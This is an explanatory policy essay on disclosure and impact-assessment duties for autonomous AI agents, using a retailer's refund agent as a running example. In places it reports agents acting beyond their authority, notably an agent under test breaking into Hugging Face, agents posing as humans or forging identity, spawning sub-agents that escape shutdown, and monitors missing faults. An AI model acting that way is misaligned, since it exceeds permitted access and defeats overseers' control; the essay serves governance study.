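# Mandatory disclosure and impact assessments for high-autonomy AI agents

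## What autonomous AI agents are, and what disclosure and impact assessment mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools that change something outside itself. Companies run agents that write software, screen job applications, pay invoices and handle customer complaints. High-autonomy agents complete most of a task alone, with a person only watching or approving the critical steps. Because these agents act where earlier systems only advised, some people want laws requiring the organisations behind them to disclose what the agents can do, to assess in advance whom they may affect, or both.

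### From answering to acting

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but another page of the site ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and later claimed the reduction, which Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The tribunal described a chatbot as an automated system that provides information in response to a person's prompts. This chatbot only provided information, and the harm came about because Moffatt relied on its answer when he bought the tickets.

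An AI agent handling a refund request would pay or refuse the refund itself. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents. It does not count simple chatbots as agents, because their language models do not control the workflow. To build an agent, a developer gives a language model a goal, some instructions and a list of functions it may call. When the model requests a function call, the surrounding software (often called scaffolding) runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

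*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer support desk run by an AI agent with seven tools. The agent's written instructions are to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the item is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and then reply. The refund tool will pay out even if nobody has checked eligibility, as Mohammadi says a real payments system would, and the customer receives the same reply as after a proper refund. A second AI model that saw only the request and the reply could not tell these faulty runs from the clean ones. The same model caught every faulty run when it was given the full record and told to check each step. Anyone who has to describe or assess an agent therefore needs a record of its steps.

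Agents also have to adjust as they work. One task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, involves a customer who wants to return or exchange five items from one order. In one variant, the policy gives a return window of 45 days instead of 30 when the agent first reads it, so one more item qualifies. In another, the first refund is marked "processing", and the agent has to check again to learn whether the payment went through or failed.

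There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions: OpenAI's stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, without setting a cutoff for what counts as an agent: complex goals, complex environments, independent planning, and direct action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, turns similar properties into yes-or-no tests for inclusion, such as making at least three tool calls without help and being able to write to a computer as well as read from it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's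 main law on AI, does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act's broader term "AI system" covers agents anyway, and identifies five working features: planning, calling outside tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, changing things in the outside world, and adapting to results.

These lists largely overlap and disagree mostly on minor points. For lawmakers, the most important feature is probably that agents can act directly. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that the human sets the goal but lets the agent choose the means, and the surprises come from the means. For example, a retailer might ask an agent to resolve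 complaints without specifying how.

### Autonomy is not capability

An AI agent's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is how far it acts without a human directing or approving each step, so a more autonomous agent is not necessarily a more capable one. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the example of a user who requests a report on the economic effects of generative AI. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and vary only the user's role, from operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help, to observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a governance scheme on the same idea, in which an organisation considers an agent's capability when deciding how much autonomy to allow it, but capability alone does not determine the decision.

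Businesses can choose between an agent that acts alone and one that assists a person even for routine tasks such as refunds. On one day in November 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced features of both kinds for the same customer-service platform. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes an agent that looks up an order and processes the refund with no human involved. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes an agent that pulls the order history, calculates the refund and starts the return while guiding a human representative through the case. A retailer can also combine the two approaches. OpenAI advises human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent grows, which leaves the agent to process small ones on its own.

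An agent's autonomy setting can change overnight while the model stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission as it works or run in an "auto mode" that lets it continue for longer without interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the new default for customers on four of its plans. Tests of the model's skill would not detect that change. Requiring a human to approve every step may also provide much less control than it seems to. According to the same announcement, users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, but still takes the figure as a sign that review can become a habit.

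An agent's autonomy alone does not show how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can affect very little. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between human approval, which depends on how the system is designed, and reversibility, which depends on the action itself. For example, a retailer can decide who must approve a refund, but not how easily the money can be recovered from a stranger's bank account.

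### Who knows what

One agent usually involves several organisations. In the refund case, an AI company trains the model, and a software company may build the agent on top of it. Both are developers ("providers" in EU law), and Nannini and colleagues stress that they can be separate firms with separate legal duties. The retailer that uses the agent to handle refunds is the deployer, and the shopper who types the request is the user. An affected third party is someone who did not make the request but is affected by the result. In one of Mohammadi's test scenarios, a customer claims a refund on someone else's order, and the third party is the person who owns that order.

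Each of them sees a different part of the risk. Reed and colleagues, who label the roles slightly differently, find that developers know their models' limits and known failure modes but not how customers will use them. Firms that adapt a model to a particular business are often smaller and less technically skilled, yet they make their changes in the setting where harm occurs. The organisation that runs the agent best understands how it uses the agent, and therefore what damage a failure would do, but it may never hear of weaknesses found earlier in the supply chain. The shopper sees a reply, and the third party may not know that an AI was involved, since most of the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued do not disclose this by default.

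Reed and colleagues give commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason that firms don't share this knowledge, but two of the other reasons they give are harder to fix. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way several firms' components interact and appear only once the agent is running. The behaviour of general-purpose models is also often hard to predict, "even for developers", according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly.

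A law that requires only the AI company to answer questions will produce a good account of its tests but almost nothing about the retailer's customers. If only the retailer has to answer, the account will cover its customers but include almost nothing about the tests.

### Disclosure and assessment

A capability disclosure is a statement to the public, a regulator or a customer describing what an agent can do, how its developer tested it and what its limits are. An impact assessment is a documented study of whom an activity may affect, how it may affect them, and what the responsible organisation will do about it. The organisation conducts the study before the activity begins and updates it while the activity continues.

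| | Capability disclosure | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually at release, and again when the product changes | Before the activity starts, with later updates |
| Author | Usually the developer | Usually the deployer, or whoever proposes the activity |
| Audience | The public, customers or a regulator | The organisation's own decision-makers first; sometimes a regulator or the public |
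| Legal effect | A false or missing statement can bring penalties or claims | Starting without one can break the law; a worrying finding seldom forbids the activity by itself |

A disclosure describes the agent itself, and much of it will be true wherever the agent runs, while an impact assessment describes the agent's use in a particular setting. For the refund agent, a disclosure might give its error rate on test cases, the tools it can call and the payment size at which it stops for human review. An assessment would cover which customers it is likely to refuse wrongly, whether people who write poor English fare worse, what happens to a shopper who needs the money that week, and who at the company will hear an appeal.

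Disclosure and impact assessment can each exist without the other. An AI company can publish detailed test results for a model without anyone having studied its effect on any retailer's customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, but does not require it to publish the result. The organisation has to share the assessment with the regulator only if the regulator asks for it, or if the remaining risk is so high that the organisation must consult the regulator before processing starts. Some laws require both an assessment and its publication.

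### Where the two ideas come from

The US National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, is the oldest of these laws combining impact assessment with disclosure, and the model for most later ones. It requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the likely effects and the alternatives, and the public can read it and comment. The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option. The US Supreme Court said in 1989 that the Act allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one. Many countries copied the requirement, and researchers still disagree about the results.

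Impact assessments then spread to privacy law. From 2002, US federal agencies had to assess the privacy effects of new information systems that held personal data, and in 2018 the GDPR extended a similar duty to private companies across the EU. That same year the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public bodies, modeled partly on environmental impact statements. Canada adopted a version in 2019. Federal departments answer a questionnaire about each automated decision system, and the score determines how much human involvement and outside review the system needs. Article 27 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. High-risk systems are those that fall under the Act's main duties because of their intended use or their role in a regulated product.

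Unlike a dam, which stays more or less as designed, an AI agent can gain new tools and build up memory after it is assessed, so that its behaviour moves away from what the assessors examined. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime drift.

Disclosure about AI has a shorter history and began as a voluntary practice among researchers. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and reports its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. System cards also cover the product around the model, including its safeguards and testers' attempts to break them. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023, and system cards have since become customary at large AI companies. Staufer and colleagues listed model cards and system cards among about a dozen documentation formats, and found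 none made for agents apart from the "agent cards" in their own index and its 2024 predecessor.

### Four positions

People disagree about what the law should require, and of whom. Supporters of duties triggered by autonomy want disclosure and an impact assessment for every agent that acts with more than a set degree of independence, whatever it is used for. Defenders of existing risk-based law reply that the danger comes from how a system is used, and that current rules on high-risk uses, personal data and product safety already cover agents if regulators apply them. Advocates of narrower duties would require only notices to the people who deal with an agent and regular transparency reports from its developer, without a full assessment for each deployment. Those who want stronger measures think companies' reports about themselves will never be enough. They call for registration, outside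 audits, legal duties of loyalty to the user and, for some agents, a ban.

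## The case for duties triggered by autonomy

Supporters of an autonomy trigger think that a system's independence should be enough to require someone to report on it, because agents can harm people directly and outsiders cannot see where they run or what powers they have. Lawmakers have so far identified risky AI mainly by its intended use or the computing power used to train it, and supporters argue that both tests can miss a general-purpose agent.

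### Harm without a human in between

Toner and colleagues compare a chatbot that advises a human hacker with an agent that carries out the intrusion itself. The hacker with the chatbot still has to understand the advice, act on it and keep going when something fails. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Visibility into AI Agents* that when an agent does this work instead, it can take several serious actions in quick succession before anyone notices, and the user's lack of skill no longer limits the result.

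This worry became real in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the breach alongside other tests in which agents took unauthorised actions, all within about two months.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes the broader claim that risks to people grow with each bit of control a user gives up. Its evidence is a review of recent agent products and research on agents, which can show that more kinds of harm become possible but not how often they happen. As the agent with only a calculator illustrates, the concern is independence combined with the power to change something that matters, such as a bank balance. A trigger that measured independence alone would therefore be a slightly inaccurate guide to risk.

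### What outsiders can see

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. They concentrate on deployed agents because tests before release cannot cover what customers do later. Two copies of the same model may have different tools and instructions, and so behave quite differently. Their definition of a deployed agent includes one that a bank builds only for its own use.

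Some harms become visible only across many agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most in the long term. The agent screens applications, runs interviews, makes the decisions and later rates the people it hired. Bias could persist for years, and the worst of it might show only when someone compares many companies. Agents that trade with one another could also set off a feedback loop like the one between trading algorithms in the "flash crash" of 2010, and no one could explain it from a single agent's record.

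The main difficulty for a court is determining which AI took an action. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, raises this problem and predicts billions of agents that merge, split and dissolve at machine speed.

There are few figures on how little organisations can see of the agents running in their systems. Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *RELEASE* (2026), issued with a bill on agent security, says that most organisations have no reliable way to know how many unauthorised agents they have, but gives no number. The National Law Review cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 14.4% of organisations reported that their agents go live with full security approval. This doesn't show how many agents go unnoticed, because a company can know about an agent it never approved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace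 of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and publishes figures on, among other things, how well the company oversees its own agents.

The deployer can usually observe an agent better than anyone else can, because the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the deployer's systems and can be recorded there. For these agents, a law would mostly require deployers to share information they already have or could easily collect. Agents that employees switch on without telling anyone are a harder problem, because the organisation doesn't know they are running.

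### What intended use and training compute miss

The main duties of the EU AI Act depend largely on what a system is for. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, accepts this approach for systems confined to one domain but finds it harder to apply to general-purpose AI. A retailer might use the same office agent to sort job applications, which the Act treats as high-risk, and to issue refunds, which it does not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which argues for its own registration scheme for agents, says the Act's registration duty covers only providers of the high-risk systems listed in an annex. A refund agent would not be on that list.

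Training compute is a cruder test than autonomy. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed under that figure, including some that advanced the frontier. The order's threshold would exempt these models even when they run an agent with access to a company's bank account.

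OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A trigger based on loss would therefore not reflect much of the training that makes a model useful as an agent.

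These points are stronger as objections to the existing triggers than as support for using autonomy. Interface concedes that autonomy is harder to measure than compute, because it depends on the design of the interface, the tools available and how closely users watch the agent. Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates as one way to establish an agent's level of autonomy. Lawmakers could also avoid the measurement problem by basing the duties on company size.

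Regulators could instead hold firms responsible for results, however independently the agent acted. Reed and colleagues find that such rules appear to solve the autonomy problem but weaken in practice. No system of governance prevents every failure, so regulators struggle to justify heavy penalties for isolated ones, and the standard becomes something like due diligence. A firm accused of falling short would then need records of what its agent did, so this approach also depends on visibility.

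### What the proposals would require

Among the main proposals, only the Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) calls for an outright mandate. The Center, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, asked Congress to create an "Autonomy Passport", a compulsory federal registration for agents. Chan and colleagues offer designs that a mandate could adopt, but say they are not advocating immediate implementation. Interface's scale is meant first to help courts decide who pays for a harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a reporting scheme that could be either voluntary or part of a law.

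| Proposal | Who provides information | What | When | To whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy Passport (Center for AI Policy) | The company releasing the agent | What the agent can do, where it can operate, its safety tests, an emergency contact | Before release | A federal registration system | A federal agency can suspend the agent |
| Visibility measures (Chan and colleagues) | The deployer, sometimes the provider of a tool | Identifiers, warnings from live monitoring, logs | During use | Parties to the interaction; investigators and regulators where needed | None fixed; services could refuse unidentified agents |
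| Five-level scale (Interface) | Nobody has to file | The agent's level, judged from its scope, its tools and the user's control | Mainly after a harm | A court | Damages |
| Responsible reporting (Kolt and colleagues) | Developers of frontier models | Training and uses; risks and incidents; safeguards | Left open | Government in full; other developers and outside experts in part | Loss of a deposit if voluntary; penalties for misreporting if law |

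The Passport would apply to agents with advanced capabilities such as handling money, controlling devices or running code. Registration and audit would begin at Level 2 of the Center's scale. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian government networks, could quickly suspend a deployment that went wrong. A professional such as a doctor or grid engineer would have to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure.

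Despite the name, the Center's examples mostly describe what an agent can do rather than how independently it acts. A coding agent runs code even when its user approves every command. Focusing on capabilities makes the test easier to apply and fits the worry about power better than a pure measure of independence would, but it could also cover a great many ordinary products. Timing is a more serious weakness. The duty to register arises before release, but the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was still being tested, so the duty would not have covered the best-known incident of 2026.

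Chan and colleagues' measures apply while the agent is running. An agent identifier is a tag on an agent's output, such as a line in a request to a payment service. The tag can link to an "agent card" that lists test results, past incidents, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. If the public reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the card, then tell the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

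Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions for problems and intervenes when it finds one, for instance by pausing a large payment until the user confirms it, much as banks do when they suspect fraud. It can catch only what it recognises at that moment, so it suits clear rules such as spending limits. Activity logs help people work out afterwards what happened. For the refund agent, a monitor could block a payment above the authorised amount, while a reviewer would see from the log that the agent never checked eligibility. Mohammadi's AI judge missed this kind of fault when it was given only the final reply.

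In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares AI agents with human agents such as employees, and warns that monitoring and enforcement might fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt still counts visibility among the principles that should govern agents, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support it.

Interface bases its approach on British law on self-driving cars, which shifts responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the technology once the car drives itself. At Levels 1 and 2 of Interface's scale for agents, the user supervises the agent closely and carries most of the liability. At Level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developer carries more of the liability. A developer wanting to limit its liability might sell a Level 3 or 4 agent with built-in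 approval steps, so companies would have an incentive to give users real control.

The brief is less clear about the middle of the scale. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at Levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users are in charge up to Level 3. A court could work around this inconsistency, but a statute that imposed a duty from a given level would need a clear threshold. Interface acknowledges that the comparison with cars also has limits. Britain requires official authorisation before a self-driving car goes on the road, but a retailer gets no such assurance about a refund agent. When the brief appeared in April 2025, no such cars were in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the liability rules worked. Interface also worries that users who expect to escape blame will deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so it would keep users partly responsible. Its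 possible next steps include audits before deployment for higher-autonomy agents and registries for the most advanced.

Kolt and colleagues specify how much each audience should learn, a question the other proposals mostly pass over. Government would receive everything, including details of upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would see test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive material about how a company builds its models. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. In the voluntary version, companies would pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. The legal version would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and protect companies from liability arising from taking part.

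Kolt and colleagues warn that some companies may run fewer rigorous safety tests if they must hand over the results, which could also happen under the Passport. Their scheme covers frontier models, meaning highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, whether or not anyone runs them as agents. A lawmaker who wanted an autonomy trigger instead could adopt only the scheme's division of audiences.

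These proposals come partly from the same people, so the overlap between them is weaker support than it looks. Noam Kolt and Markus Anderljung helped write both the visibility paper and the reporting paper, and Interface thanks Kolt for guiding its work.

### What legislatures have taken up

No legislature appears to have enacted a disclosure or assessment duty that begins at a set level of autonomy. The measures that Chan and colleagues describe have advanced furthest. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would give the US standards agency NIST a year to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it live, keeping tamper-proof logs and cutting off its access.

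The bill covers agents in general and sets no threshold of autonomy. Axios reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would face pressure to comply. The inventory would also help an organisation see its own agents but give the public no information about them.

Other bills include parts of the remaining proposals. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI firms to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, which resembles the Passport's power of suspension. Another, described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, would require audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. The AI AGENT Act would create a registry. Axios noted in September that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that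 session.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, goes further on reporting. It requires large frontier developers to publish some safety information and send other material to the state, including summaries of the risks from internal use. The law identifies those developers by training compute and revenue, so it can miss highly autonomous agents from developers below those thresholds, which is the gap that supporters of an autonomy trigger complain about.

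Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes voluntary registration in tiers. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. The next tier would record its function, deployer, access to data and autonomy classification, and would offer legal protections in return. At the top tier, the registrant would also post a bond. Werbach expects this information to make insurance for agents possible, which would give companies another reason to register. These incentives may well attract careful businesses, but a company with something to hide gains less from registering because it becomes easier to find.

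### Privacy and control

An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and banking leaves a record of much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues accept that information about agents could also be information about their users. They add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few deployers, and that governments or deployers could abuse this.

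They propose collecting less data where the risk is lower and restricting who can see what is collected. Most people with access would see only totals or records without names. An investigator who wanted to identify a user would have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. Monitoring can also be done without keeping records, and some cloud companies already sell services on those terms.

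These safeguards are convincing for monitoring but much less so for logs. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's "no-logging" service kept records for 72 hours, but bias in the hiring agent might take years to show. Chan and colleagues say that logs may have to outlast the agent. Totals would reveal the pattern, but a rejected applicant who wanted redress would need the record of that one decision, and someone would have to store it all that time. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Passport, because its entries describe a product and the company behind it. The privacy problem is therefore a good reason to limit logging to risky uses, but not to reject an autonomy trigger.

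Identifiers can also reveal less than critics fear. A design in AI Frontiers would let a business ignore an agent's identity, check only that an identifier exists, or look up specific details in a registry, depending on the size of the risk. This would limit what the business learns about a customer, but it would not stop a government from demanding the registry's contents.

Control over the market is harder to protect. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have little choice but to use those deployers, even if they logged extensively or served speakers of smaller languages badly. In one such dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon's site while posing as a human visitor. Perplexity replied that customers should be free to choose their own shopping agent. Amazon has its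 own shopping assistants, so a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would also help it shut out competitors.

Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens, and making certificates free. Their model for free certificates is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt only confirms that an applicant controls a web address, and free certificates for agents would keep the market open mainly by verifying less. A bank would want to know whether an agent is secure, and checking that costs money, which favours large deployers.

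### Agents that people run themselves

Anyone can download a model, connect it to free scaffolding and run the resulting agent on a home computer, without a deployer and without filing anything. Chan and colleagues reply that deployers probably account for a substantial share of agent activity, since in 2024 the most capable models were available only through them, but they give no count. For the remaining agents, they propose relying on the companies that every agent needs. Cloud providers could ask anyone running agents on a large scale to prove that safeguards are in place, and services such as banks could refuse agents without identifiers.

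The cloud check would miss small operations by design. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the low training figures Anthropic disclosed bad news for plans that depend on monitoring compute. The figures matter less for the cloud check, because they concern training, whereas Chan and colleagues would monitor the machines that run agents. But cheaper training lets more organisations build a capable model and run it without an outside deployer.

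Refusal by banks and shops would reach further, but they would have to be able to recognise an agent. Chan and colleagues concede that an agent can skip the official channel and use a website as a person would, and might forge or steal identity documents where a service asks for them. They expect many users to prefer the official channel because it is easier, which is a fair prediction except for users who want to hide.

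The Center for AI Policy puts catastrophic misuse first among the risks it wants the Passport to address, but a criminal planning a cyberattack is very unlikely to register. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use. Registration is much more likely to work with ordinary businesses, which have an address, customers and something to lose. A retailer whose refund agent was listed on a federal register, with its test results and an emergency contact, would have a reason to keep the entry accurate.

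Even a business willing to comply could lose track of its agents, because an agent can start other agents to do part of its work. Chan and colleagues knew of no method for detecting when this had happened, so stopping the registered agent might leave the others running.

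## What an impact assessment of an agent would contain

An impact assessment of an agent would list what the agent can do and to whom, record its limits and test results, and explain how people can stop it or appeal against its decisions. EU law specifies what fundamental rights and data protection assessments must contain, but neither set of requirements is specific to agents. Four recent documents supply most of what is missing, each for a different purpose.

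Nannini and colleagues set out twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11, for companies that supply agents in the EU. The first three establish what the product is in law, including how many AI systems it contains and whether it is high-risk. Steps 3 to 7 cover quality management, risk management, data, human oversight and security. Steps 8 and 9 identify the other laws that apply, step 10 is the formal check that a high-risk product meets the AI Act's requirements, and step 11 is monitoring after release.

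The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), addresses organisations that deploy agents. It starts with how severe and how likely a failure would be, then turns to ways of limiting both. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

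The other two are more general. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is an international standard that covers all kinds of AI systems and has sections on benefits, harms, foreseeable misuse and the people affected. In *EEFA*, Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) propose a way to score an agent's conduct from records of what it did, but they have not yet applied it to a real agent.

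Suppose a retailer's refund agent handles 4,000 cases a day. It wrongly pays refunds in 0.2% of cases, at an average of €80 each, and wrongly refuses them in 1%. It can pay up to €500 per refund and make up to 300 refunds an hour, and the retailer would need two hours to stop it. An assessment of this agent could have eight parts. The last column of the table is a judgement, because the four documents give little guidance on who should see what.

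| Part | Question | Evidence | Who holds it | Who should see the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and alternatives | Why use an agent, and what else would do the job? | Error rates, costs and waiting times without the agent | Deployer | The public, in summary |
| Inventory | What can the agent do, and to which systems and people? | Lists of tools, data flows and accounts | Developer and deployer; operators of outside tools | Regulator in full; the public by type of action |
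| Permissions and spending limits | How much could go wrong before someone stopped it? | Settings in the payment and access systems | Deployer and its payment provider | Regulator and auditor |
| Autonomy and approval | Which actions go ahead without a person? | Approval rules; reviewers' decisions and response times | Deployer | Customers in outline; regulator in full |
| Tests | How often does the whole agent fail, and how? | Repeated runs with realistic tools and policies | Developer for the model; deployer for the whole agent | Error rates to the public; test cases to an auditor |
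| Effects on others | Who else bears the consequences? | Errors by customer group; staff experience; records of other agents | Deployer, workers and the people affected | The public and the workforce |
| Monitoring, stopping and redress | How soon would someone notice, and how would a customer get the money back? | Alert records, stop drills and appeal results | Deployer | Appeal route to every customer; alert settings to the regulator |
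| Reassessment | Which changes reopen the assessment? | Version history of the model, tools and limits | Developer and deployer | Regulator and auditor |

### Purpose and alternatives

The assessment should begin by explaining why the retailer wants an agent. IMDA advises organisations to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits, and notes that fixed software suits some tasks better. The retailer already has most of the evidence it needs to do this. If its staff wrongly refuse refunds in 2% of cases, an agent that does so in 1% is an improvement. If a simple rule can settle most returns correctly, the retailer may need the agent only for the rest.

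Dayos, a software company whose account IMDA includes as a case study, made this comparison task by task before letting an agent handle internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it suggests a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, which include security changes.

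Nannini and colleagues treat purpose as a question of legal classification. They warn that a supplier cannot simply declare that its product is not for high-risk use if the product's tools make such use easy. For example, a customer service agent could become high-risk if it contributed to credit or insurance decisions. The retailer's statement of purpose should therefore name the uses it has ruled out and explain how it blocks them.

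### The inventory

Nannini and colleagues think a supplier's most basic task is to list every external action the agent can take, along with the data it uses, the systems it reaches and the people whose rights are at stake. Their entry for a customer service agent includes searching a knowledge base, fetching order histories, issuing refunds, changing orders and scheduling callbacks. The systems behind those actions include a customer database, a payment gateway and an email or chat service.

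They then ask whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a smart device or a related service, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector such as medicine or finance. Each "yes" identifies a law that may apply.

These questions are useful for finding relevant laws but much less useful for finding harms. An ordinary retailer would probably give the same answers for a tool that looks up orders as for one that pays refunds, although only the second can move money. IMDA's risk factors capture such differences. They include whether the agent can change data or only read it, how many kinds of action it can take, whether it reaches outside systems, and how easily someone could reverse the result. An inventory that recorded these facts beside each tool would serve both purposes.

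The inventory should also come first, because a company can hardly judge the risks of actions it has not yet listed. Nannini and colleagues place the inventory at step 9, five steps after risk management.

Listing the people affected takes more thought than listing the tools. The refund tool affects the person claiming the refund and, if that person is an impostor, the real owner of the order. The email tool affects whoever receives the message.

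No single organisation can complete the inventory. The developer knows which tools come with the agent, and the retailer knows which ones it has added. The companies that run outside tools know what happens to the data they receive, but Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act places almost no duties on them. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the companies whose tools they use, but a supplier cannot sign one in advance with the provider of a tool that the agent finds while running. The inventory is therefore reliable only if the agent has to choose from a fixed list of tools. IMDA recommends approved lists for one common type of tool server and a central register of every agent's identity and permissions.

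### Permissions and spending limits

The sources agree most closely on permissions. Nannini and colleagues argue that if a model should not delete files, the software around it should not offer that action. They do not consider an instruction to the model a security control, because the model may ignore it or an attacker may override it. IMDA also prefers limits that work by fixed rules, and suggests extra monitoring or human review where such limits are not possible.

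In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, runs its monthly payroll with an agent. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker could not trick it into revealing them.

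A reviewer can check limits like these without predicting how the model will behave. In the refund example, 300 refunds an hour for two hours at €500 each give a maximum loss of €300,000, whatever the model's error rate. Losing that much would probably take a serious fault or an attack, because the agent would have to pay every refund wrongly and at the cap.

Mistakes ordinarily cost far less. At 4,000 cases a day, a 0.2% rate of wrongful refunds produces eight a day, which cost €640 in total. A reviewer who saw only that figure might conclude that mistakes hardly matter.

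The higher figure is also a reason to tighten the limit on total payments. If every case ended in an €80 refund and cases arrived evenly around the clock, the agent would pay out about €13,300 an hour. A limit of €20,000 an hour would let it work normally and cut the maximum loss over two hours to €40,000. Lowering the €500 cap would also help, but would send more honest customers with expensive purchases to a queue.

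### Autonomy and human approval

This part of the assessment would state which actions the agent takes alone. The sources use "autonomy" in different ways, which could confuse anyone who combined them. IMDA counts the agent's autonomy among the factors that make failure more likely, and treats the damage a failure could do separately. Pallikala and Hariprasad score "autonomy preservation", meaning the user's control over the agent, so an agent that often stops to ask would score well.

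MSD, a drug company in another of IMDA's case studies, already uses something like an autonomy trigger internally. It sorts agents into five levels according to their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light check, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top also go to the company's technical architects for review and, where appropriate, testing.

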